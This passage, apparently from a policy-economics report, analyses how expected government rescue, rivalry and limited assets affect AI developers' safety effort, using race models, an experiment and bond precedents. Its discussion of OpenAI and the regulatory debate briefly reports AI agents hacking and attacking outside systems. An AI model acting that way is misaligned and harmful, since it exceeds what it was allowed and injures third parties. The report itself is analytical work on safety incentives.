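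Who is right depends largely on how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. If a year or two is enough, a national law could give developers most of the time they need. If it takes much longer, a developer that relaxes its safety effort because it expects such a law is making the mistake of false confidence described in the first section, even if Congress passes everything Amodei proposes.

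### Three explanations for the same request

A developer that asks for rules may be leaving the work to the regulator, doing the work while it waits, or asking for help with something it cannot achieve alone. In Anthropic's case, the public record fits the last two explanations better. The company took on evaluators before any law required them, and most of what it has left to governments is coordination that no single developer could achieve. A longer waiting period is a less clear case, because Anthropic could adopt one now if it were willing to fall behind its competitors.

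OpenAI's record is more mixed. When Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, he also listed measures that the company was taking itself. But according to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That suggests the company was putting too little effort into safety at the time, though pressure to release products would explain this at least as well as a belief that regulators would deal with the problem.

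Voluntary effort seems to have grown in late 2026 at the same time as the threat of regulation. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. Maxwell and colleagues would predict more voluntary effort from companies that hope to forestall a law. However, developers had also just seen AI agents attack outside systems, which was reason enough to take more care.

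A change in the likelihood of a federal law could help distinguish these explanations, if nothing else changed at the same time. If the bills in Congress failed and stronger rules became unlikely for several years, companies that had been acting to prevent a law would probably cut back on safety work, while those that had been leaving work to the regulator would probably do more of it themselves. A developer that wanted the law to solve a coordination problem would probably keep the measures that were worth taking alone, but still be unwilling to take the more burdensome ones unless its rivals did too.

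## Government as insurer of last resort for AI companies

A government could guarantee an AI developer's debts, pay its damages or clean up after an accident. Developers that expect such help might take more risk, as many banks seem to do when they expect a rescue. In November 2025, remarks by two OpenAI executives set off a public argument about such help, although the two had been talking about different things.

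### The backstop remark

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the debt that pays for AI chips and data centres. She meant a loan guarantee, under which the government repays lenders if the borrower can't. She said this could "drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI take on more debt, according to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*.

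In an interview released the same day, Sam Altman said, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". Gizmodo reported the remarks together and noted that they might sound like a joint request for a bailout. But the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) shows that Altman recorded the interview on 17 October and was answering a question about insurance from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had said that the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people worry about them even if they are safe, and asked whether AI companies would end up the same way.

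Altman replied that the government becomes the insurer of last resort whenever something gets big enough, as it had in financial crises, but that he did not expect it to write insurance policies. Cowen said a government insurer of last resort was inevitable but that he did not want one of first resort, and Altman agreed. Altman's answer could still cause confusion, because Cowen had asked about insuring a risky technology and Altman's example was the rescue of financial companies.

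Both executives quickly backed away from the idea of a guarantee. Futurism's *No Bailouts* reports that Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. On 6 November, Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that other officials, speaking anonymously, then said a backstop was not under consideration.

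OpenAI had asked for other kinds of public money, though. In March 2025 it asked the White House for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked the government to extend a chipmaking tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. A tax credit is a subsidy rather than a rescue, because a company receives it whether or not it gets into trouble.

In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Altman about these requests, saying that OpenAI seemed to be keeping its profits private while looking for ways to pass its losses to the public. Her office's press release, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), contrasts the company's commitments of nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years with its reported loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. She asked him to explain when OpenAI would seek a bailout, and to reply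 by 13 February. The White House had not answered her earlier letter about its own plans.

### Three kinds of rescue

A company may need rescuing from business failure if it earns too little to repay its debts, or from liability if it owes damages to people it has harmed. The government may also have to deal with the harm itself, by sending emergency crews to contain an accident and giving relief to the victims. Friar was talking about business failure, whereas Cowen's comparison with nuclear power was about accidents.

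The first section's model shows why the difference matters. Suppose an AI failure costs the developer 40, with 15 from lost customers and 25 in damages that fully cover the victims' losses. With k = 100 and no rescue, the developer's effort is 0.40. Sending emergency crews would cost 5 and reduce the victims' losses from 25 to 10.

| What the developer expects from the government | Developer's loss from a failure | Effort | Chance of failure | Expected harm, including the cost of emergency crews |
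|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 15.0 |
| A bailout if sales are poor, but not after an accident | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 15.0 |
| A 50 percent chance that it pays the damages | 27.5 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 18.1 |
| Free emergency crews | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 11.3 |
| Emergency crews, with a bill afterwards | 30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 10.5 |

A bailout for poor sales doesn't change effort in this example, because the developer still pays for its accidents. Help with damages lowers effort and doesn't prevent or limit the accident, so more people get hurt. Emergency crews also lower effort, but they reduce harm enough to outweigh this, especially if the developer has to pay for them. If the developer counts on free crews and they can't contain the accident, expected harm rises to 0.75 × 25, or about 18.8.

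In practice, the categories can overlap. An accident may drive away so many customers that the company can't repay its lenders. If the government rescues failing companies regardless of why they failed, it also protects the developer from losing 15 in business after an accident, and effort falls to 0.25.

### Why a guarantee affects borrowing more than alignment

A loan guarantee mainly changes how much a company can build. If lenders charged an extra 2 percentage points of interest for default risk, as in the earlier bank example, a full guarantee on $250 billion of debt would save the company about $5 billion a year, which it could use to borrow more.

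A company may get some of this benefit without a formal promise. Data centres are risky investments, and Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that investors worried about a bubble would be reassured to read that the government would bail out OpenAI.

Lenders care mostly about whether customers will pay for the product. They have little reason to ask whether a future model might pursue a hidden goal, so if a government guarantee ended their scrutiny, alignment work probably wouldn't change much. The guarantee might help that work. A company short of money has a strong reason to release a product early, and cheaper borrowing could make a delay easier to afford.

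The larger danger is that the company builds more systems. If it keeps its effort on each system at 0.40 but runs two risky systems instead of one, expected harm doubles from 15 to 30. In Trout's terms, the company takes the same care but increases its activity. Its safety spending would also double, so anyone looking only at the budget might think it had become more careful.

American railroads are an early example of companies using public credit to borrow more. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) describes how the government gave them land and low-interest loans from 1862, and they then issued their own bonds secured by the same assets. Congress subsidised the railroads for decades before it set adequate conditions, and did not create a regulator to deal with their abuses until 1887. Those abuses were mostly unfair prices rather than accidents.

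### How large a claim a developer could pay

A developer that could not pay for a disaster it caused may have little reason to prevent one, even if nobody offers a rescue. In December 2025, Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examined whether AI developers are judgment-proof in this way. The largest insurance policies for airlines and nuclear operators each provide a few billion dollars of cover. Even companies that combine several policies seem to get no more than about $20 billion. Trout therefore asked which developers would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed that much.

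A large claim would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, since each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It probably would bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI was harder to judge, because it seemed to have too little cash to pay such a claim but might raise the money from investors, unless they panicked.

Trout used figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $300 billion. Private investors now value it at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. A $20 billion claim looks more affordable at that valuation, but a company can't pay victims with its valuation, and a disaster could cause its share price to collapse just when it needed to sell shares.

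Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they might cause, is probably not the main reason they take too little care. As an informal test, Trout imagines requiring OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently. Competition for market share, overconfidence, and free-riding on rivals' safety research seem at least as important.

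This guess about the two men is plausible, but it depends on the size of the claim. The $20 billion figure is roughly the most that insurers will cover, and a disaster could do far more damage. If one caused $1 trillion of harm and the developer could pay only $200 billion, it would bear a fifth of the loss and, in the model, make a fifth of the effort that would be best for everybody. Another $20 billion of insurance would cover 2 percent of the harm. Judgment-proofness could therefore matter a great deal for the largest disasters, even at companies that could easily survive a $20 billion claim.

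Existing insurance would cover even less. Trout thinks developers' current policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on each claim. Victims would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe unless the government helped them.

### Whether developers can count on a rescue

According to Trout, charity hazard in frontier AI requires at least two conditions. A possible AI disaster has to be large enough to force the government to respond. The government also has to consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up afterwards.

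Trout thinks possible disasters meet the first condition until researchers can rule out the worst of them, such as criminals using AI to build biological weapons or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. The second condition seems increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties have come to see AI as vital. The industry's economic importance is further evidence for this. In an October 2025 analysis cited by Quartz, JPMorgan found that technology companies' AI spending had helped US output grow by 1.1 percent.

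The second condition matters less for some rescues than for others. A government would send emergency crews to a blacked-out city whether or not it cared about the company that caused the blackout, but it would need a further reason to pay that company's debts or damages. Developers can therefore count on relief for victims more safely than on other rescues, though they can't be sure that it will work or that they won't have to pay for it.

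Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill to see how much charity a government offers when it is clear who caused a disaster. The government seems to have offered little, although the companies responsible relied on its emergency services and funds, even if they later paid the money back. This resembles the last row of the table, where billing the developer preserves some of its reason to be careful.

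A government might find it harder to recover its costs after an AI disaster than after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when everyone knew whose well was leaking. If AI agents from several developers interacted and brought down a payment system, investigators might be unable to tell which company was responsible. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changes. A developer that expects this uncertainty about responsibility might act as though the government's emergency response would cost it nothing.

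The government might also punish the industry instead of saving it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that the more a developer expects a backlash, the less it can expect a bailout.

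Suppose a developer would normally lose 40 from a failure, but expects a 25 percent chance of a full bailout and a 50 percent chance of a backlash that would add 20 to its loss. Its expected loss is still 0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 40, so its effort stays at 0.40.

Governments can rescue an industry and then regulate it more strictly, as they did with banks after 2008. But such a backlash affects every company in the industry, so a careless developer bears only part of the harm, and a careful one can suffer because of a rival's accident. Fear of a backlash may therefore motivate less safety effort than the total harm to the industry would suggest.

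### The case that AI companies are replaceable

Critics of the bailout theory argue that the government could let an AI company fail without much damage. "If one fails, others will take its place," Sacks wrote in November 2025, noting that the United States had at least five major frontier developers. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, adds that technology companies are really groups of talented people who can take their skills elsewhere. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

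Jason Furman, an economist who worked on the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, also rejects the comparison with banks. *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI companies are "not too big to fail". He expects a collapse to look more like the end of the dot-com boom, which led to a shallow recession, than like the housing crash, which spread through banks, insurers and money market funds. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, but his answer gives its lenders little reason to expect a rescue.

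Debt is one important difference between big technology companies and the investment banks of 2008. Some of those banks had assets worth 40 times their own capital, so a 2.5 percent fall in the value of those assets could bankrupt them. The economist Gary Smith points out in Mind Matters that most big technology companies have little or no such leverage, and that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt the companies it owes money to.

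The government's refusal to save an AI company is easier to believe if other companies can replace it, just as resolution plans make a refusal to save a bank easier to believe. But Sacks's argument is strongest when a single company fails because of its own mistakes. If demand for AI fell sharply, several developers could get into financial trouble at once, and the survivors might not be able to replace them. Furman described the US economy as running on "one cylinder", according to Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits from Bloomberg’s Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A*, though he still thought the damage from an AI company's failure would be manageable.

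National security could also change the government's mind. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that if politicians see winning the AI race against China as existential, public money is the natural next step. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute urges policymakers to prepare now to resist future bailout demands, so he evidently doubts that today's refusals will hold.

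Whether a developer can be replaced also matters little after an accident. Customers can switch to another chatbot if OpenAI goes out of business, but a rival can't undo an attack on a power grid. Even if Furman and Sacks are right that the government would let a developer fail, it would still have to help the people the developer had harmed.

### A public stake and a private guarantee

In 2026, the discussion moved from loan guarantees to public ownership. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been privately pitching officials for months on a government stake in AI companies, and that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put 50 percent of AI companies' voting shares into such a fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the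 company, though the talks were very preliminary.

OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes, but none had said they would, according to Tom's Hardware. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company.

Furman warned in 2025 that public stakes imply a later rescue, and thought the government should put no money into AI companies. A 5 percent stake in a company valued at $850 billion would be worth $42.5 billion. Protecting that stake would alone be a poor reason to spend hundreds of billions on a bailout. But if millions of citizens received dividends from the fund that held it, politicians might find it harder to let the company fail.

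A stake could also make the government a more lenient regulator. Axios notes that it would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If blocking a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would lose about $4 billion on its shares. A government that also counted the harm from an accident might still block the model, but the loss would be immediate and visible, while nobody would see the accident it had prevented. If the government did become more lenient, the developer would have less reason to fear that poor safety work would delay its product.

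Meanwhile, OpenAI sought a guarantee from a private company. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reports that Nvidia was considering one for a huge data centre campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion in financing for chips. Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be supporting its own customer.

Like a public guarantee, a private one can make borrowing cheaper, but Nvidia would be risking its own money and so would have a reason to watch how OpenAI ran its business. It would have less reason to watch for harm to outsiders, unless that harm threatened OpenAI's ability to pay. The deal would also weaken Smith's argument that OpenAI's creditors could easily absorb its failure. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could owe lenders up to $250 billion just as it lost one of its largest customers, and the government might have to decide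 whether to rescue Nvidia.

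## An experimental AI race and the rival explanation

A developer that expects no rescue may still put little effort into safety, because a competitor would overtake it if it slowed down. Researchers have built mathematical models of this for more than a decade, and a recent experiment had people compete in a small race of the same kind. The models show clearly how rivalry could reduce safety effort. The experiment supports them on some points, but less strongly than its title suggests.

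### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants, and each played a company racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

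Players earned points worth 2 pence each. In each round, two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won a much larger prize of 100 points, which players split if they tied.

The winner, but not the losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

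The table gives a player's expected points in a race of average length, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 60 percent, both players do best if both stay safe. But a player who expects the rival to be unsafe should be unsafe too, because that choice yields 27.2 points instead of 5.4. A reasonable choice can therefore leave both players worse off than if both had stayed safe.

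From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels, and found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later. Players in that version chose unsafe development slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for players' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

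### Copying the rival and catching up

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind the rival. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After rounds in which the player had been unsafe, the estimated odds were slightly lower for players who were further behind. These comparisons are hard to interpret because unsafe choices move players ahead, so the leaders include many people who would choose unsafe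 development from any position. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. It does show that people often choose unsafe development when nobody has offered to rescue them. They also weren't passing losses to outsiders, since a setback cost only the winner. But the game was short and the stakes were a few pounds, and a real developer also has to think about regulators, its reputation and several competitors.

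### What a rescue would add to the game

If the organisers had promised to cancel one setback in three, a maximum risk of 90 percent would in effect have become 60 percent, and players at those two levels behaved almost identically. Cancelling five setbacks in six would have reduced 60 percent to 10 percent, where unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common than at 60 percent. If people treat a possible rescue simply as a lower risk, only a nearly certain rescue would have made much difference in this game.

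They may not treat it that way, so a direct test would be better. Researchers could run the game with and without a rival, and with and without a promised rescue. People playing alone could win the prize by covering a set distance. If the promise made them choose unsafe development more often, this would be moral hazard without rivalry. If it changed behaviour only when there was a rival, its main effect would be to make racing less risky. Another group could face the same lower risk with no mention of a rescue, which would show whether the promise itself matters.

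### Why teams cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

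Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams minded each other's success only half as much, they would take every precaution.

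In this model, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

### When rivals can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research outside the firms advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. The firms run no risk while their capabilities stay within what this research has made safe. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. In the simplest version, it happens at a constant rate λ.

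A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because each also gains from the other's slower progress. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these losses are 1 and 0.5. The firms can't sustain restraint if λ is below 0.5, and they won't both keep racing if it is above 1. Between those values, either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last, so the firms' expectations of each other matter, as they did for players facing a maximum risk of 60 percent.

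If outside safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.1, and firms find it easier to hold back because they lose less by waiting. The prospect of outside help makes these firms more careful, the opposite of moral hazard. But the firms cannot do safety research themselves, so the model excludes the possibility that outside help would crowd out their own work.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before the rival reacts. So whether knowledge about rivals is dangerous depends partly on whether firms can respond to it. AI companies can, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond is the more realistic one here.

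### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

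Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of happening either way and would mean a loss of 100 for the firm. If the firm stays out, its expected loss is 30. Joining might add a 35 percent chance of a prize worth 20, which would reduce the expected loss to 23. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a catastrophe common to all players does not affect their decision to race. This reasoning weakens if the firm's own entry makes the catastrophe much more likely.

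The effect of extra competitors is less settled than the effect of having one at all. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025, *Competitively irresponsible*) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones reduce recklessness.

### How much of the hurry is rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate rivalry from harm that falls on others. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. Each lab therefore has two reasons to move faster than the group would want. Arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize, and the lab counts only a third of the loss that its speed risks.

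Racing labs take the same 18 months to get through the period of rapid progress from Gan's model of when to pause, with the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common speed to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, while keeping the contest but making each lab count the whole loss lowers it to 33 percent.

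The contest thus accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points if Gan removes it first, but only 27 if Gan removes it second. The two causes multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, this average falls to 44 percent.

These figures depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the figures do not measure rivalry in the real industry. If real labs hurry partly because they are optimistic or expect a rescue, this method would count that extra speed as an effect of the contest.

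### When safety becomes cheaper

Rivalry can also increase risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of developers that can accept more risk for better performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that competition can eliminate the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough.

A simple example shows how. Let two developers choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and let S be the amount of safety work available to both. As in the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If the prize is fixed and a disaster would destroy it, the first developer maximises

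p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × exp(−(p₁ + p₂)/(2S))

With equal developers, each chooses performance p = S, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−1), or about 0.37. Doubling S doubles performance and leaves that chance unchanged. Rivalry causes all of this compensation, because a developer without a rival would already be sure of the prize and would have no reason to take the risk. In Trammell's model of a single lab, the compensation came from the value of more capable AI itself.

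As in Trammell's model, developers stop compensating when they reach a limit. If nobody can raise performance above 4, increasing S from 4 to 8 raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 0.61. Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is very unlikely to make the race more dangerous overall.

Gan finds that labs partly compensate for better safety research by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, the added speed cancels up to about a third of the benefit.

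### Safeguards that depend on a competitor's

Some companies have written this kind of response to rivals into their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, these companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection. They reason that doing so adds little to the danger the competitor has already created. For example, a criminal who can already get help from one chatbot gains little from a second.

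GovAI objects that the harm from many kinds of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a company has 100 million users and its chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in a million of them. A competitor with 10 million users has a rate of harm five times as high. Together, the two chatbots harm 150 people. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to match its competitor's, the total rises to 550.

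A company may also misjudge a competitor's model, since capabilities and safeguards are hard to evaluate from outside. If several companies have similar rules, one careless release could lead them all to weaken their safeguards at once. Standards could also slip through small, unnoticed changes. Such rules give a company a formal reason to copy a less careful rival, much as the players in the experiment did. The company can argue that its own decision adds little harm, so it need not expect anyone to repair the harm later.

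### Telling the explanations apart

Rivalry, harm that falls on outsiders, optimism and expected rescue can each lead a developer to spend equally little on safety. The cause affects which safety work the developer neglects and what would make it do more.

| Explanation | Work the developer neglects most | What should raise its effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Work that delays training or release | Rivals slow down too |
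| Harm to outsiders | Protection for people who are not customers | The developer has to pay for that harm |
| Optimism | Work on dangers it thinks unlikely | Evidence that the danger is real |
| Expected rescue | Work it expects someone or something to do later | The rescue becomes less likely |

Among these changes, higher damages would be a weaker test, because they would probably raise effort under every explanation by making failure more expensive for any developer that thinks it possible. But if a developer protected its paying customers carefully and neglected everyone else, the most likely cause would be that the harm falls on outsiders.

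Researchers could test whether rivalry reduces safety effort by looking at moments when a competitor falls behind for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a chip shortage. A developer that had been reducing safety work to keep up should then allow more time for testing, while one that was relying on future tools to make its systems safe would have no new reason to change its plans.

Optimism is harder to isolate. In Jensen and colleagues' model, an optimist believes that a given amount of spending buys more safety than it does. A developer that expects automated research to succeed is also optimistic, but about future tools rather than current ones. Asking its staff to estimate today's risk with and without those tools would help separate the two beliefs. A serious accident would not distinguish them, because it could change the developer's view of the danger, its legal costs and its rivals'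 behaviour at once.

The clearest test of expected rescue would be how developers respond to bad news about the rescue. Suppose a large trial showed that automated researchers could not do an important kind of alignment work. If developers had been leaving that work to AI, they should assign more people to it. The same news would make safety work look more expensive, which by itself would reduce effort, so an increase would be strong evidence that they had been counting on the rescue. Researchers could compare developers that had planned to automate the work with those that had not, since both would still be in the same race. Total safety budgets would be too crude a measure, because a developer might pay for the extra work by cutting other safety work.

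Even a good test would not give each cause a fixed share of the reduction in effort. In the first section's example, the level of effort best for everybody was 0.80, but limited assets and an expected rescue together reduced actual effort to 0.20. Removing either cause alone would raise effort by 0.20, to 0.40. Removing the other as well would raise it by 0.40, to 0.80, so whichever cause researchers removed second would seem to matter twice as much.

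## Institutional designs that counter the effect

If developers put less effort into safety because they expect a rescue, a government can try to remove the prospect of rescue, charge developers for it in advance, or require the safety work regardless. Four criteria help to judge any such design: whether the rescue depends on the developer's earlier safety effort, whether the developer pays before anything goes wrong, whether the arrangement will hold when disaster comes, and whether anyone can measure what it requires. The evidence comes mostly from oil and nuclear power, and none of the designs below does well on all four.

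### A pledge of no rescue

A government can announce that it won't bail out AI developers, as David Sacks did in 2025, but this raises safety effort only to the extent that developers believe it. In the opening model, with L = 40 and k = 100, if developers think the pledge has a one in five chance of holding, the probability of rescue falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and effort rises only from 0.20 to 0.24.

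Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, assumes that government pledges not to rescue AI developers will fail, and concludes that the government should at least charge developers for the cover it provides. A pledge costs developers nothing in advance and treats careful and careless ones alike.

A narrower pledge would be easier to keep. The government could promise to help victims and keep essential services running, but let the developer's owners lose their money, much as bail-in does with banks. To keep services running, the government would need a second company ready to run the failed developer's models for hospitals and payment systems. But the pledge would affect only developers that were counting on public money, so one that expects automated researchers to solve alignment would have no reason to change its plans.

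### Deposits that a developer can lose

Suppose that a developer has to hand over a deposit D before it deploys a system, and loses it if the system fails, even if a rescue then repairs the harm. The best effort becomes

e = [(1 − r)L + D]/k

With L = 40, k = 100 and r = 0.5, a deposit of 20 restores effort from 0.20 to 0.40. Rescue still repairs half the failures, so the probability of unrepaired failure is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, compared with 0.40 without the deposit. The government must not return the deposit when it rescues the developer. If the developer expects to get it back after a rescue, effort rises only to 0.5 × 60/100 = 0.30.

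Oil companies in Texas have had to post something similar. A company should plug a well at the end of its life to stop it leaking, but some go bankrupt or walk away first and leave the "orphan" well to the state. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which is money the state can claim if the company doesn't meet its obligations. Insurers usually provide this money in exchange for a premium. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, they based the premium on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

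Texas passed the law in June 2001. From March 2002, each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies still waiting to renew.

Companies leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month in total before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Boomhower's online appendix also reports 25 percent fewer violations of water protection rules per site and 69 percent fewer blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig. With Louisiana as the comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts is 51 percent. Texas's other rule changes around that time were mostly procedural, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

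Only part of this came from companies taking more care. The share of companies leaving the industry that year rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent. Small companies that stayed produced about 5 percent less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The large companies' violations barely changed.

Deposits may do less in AI than they did in Texas, where the law worked mainly on companies too poor to pay for the damage they might do. The most dangerous AI systems are likely to come from a few rich developers, and a deposit that would drive a start-up out of the industry might have little influence on Alphabet's behavior.

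Later experience with bonds suggests other problems. The US Government Accountability Office found that 84 percent of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay for the clean-up. A bond requirement also gives little protection if only weak insurers will sell the bonds. In the coal industry, well-capitalised insurers stopped providing them as production declined, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026).

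Companies can also shed the obligation by selling the well. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states, which found that transferred idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells transferred to small companies were especially unlikely to have been plugged. An AI developer could similarly move a risky project into a thinly funded subsidiary, so the deposit should be tied to the system rather than to its owner.

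### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

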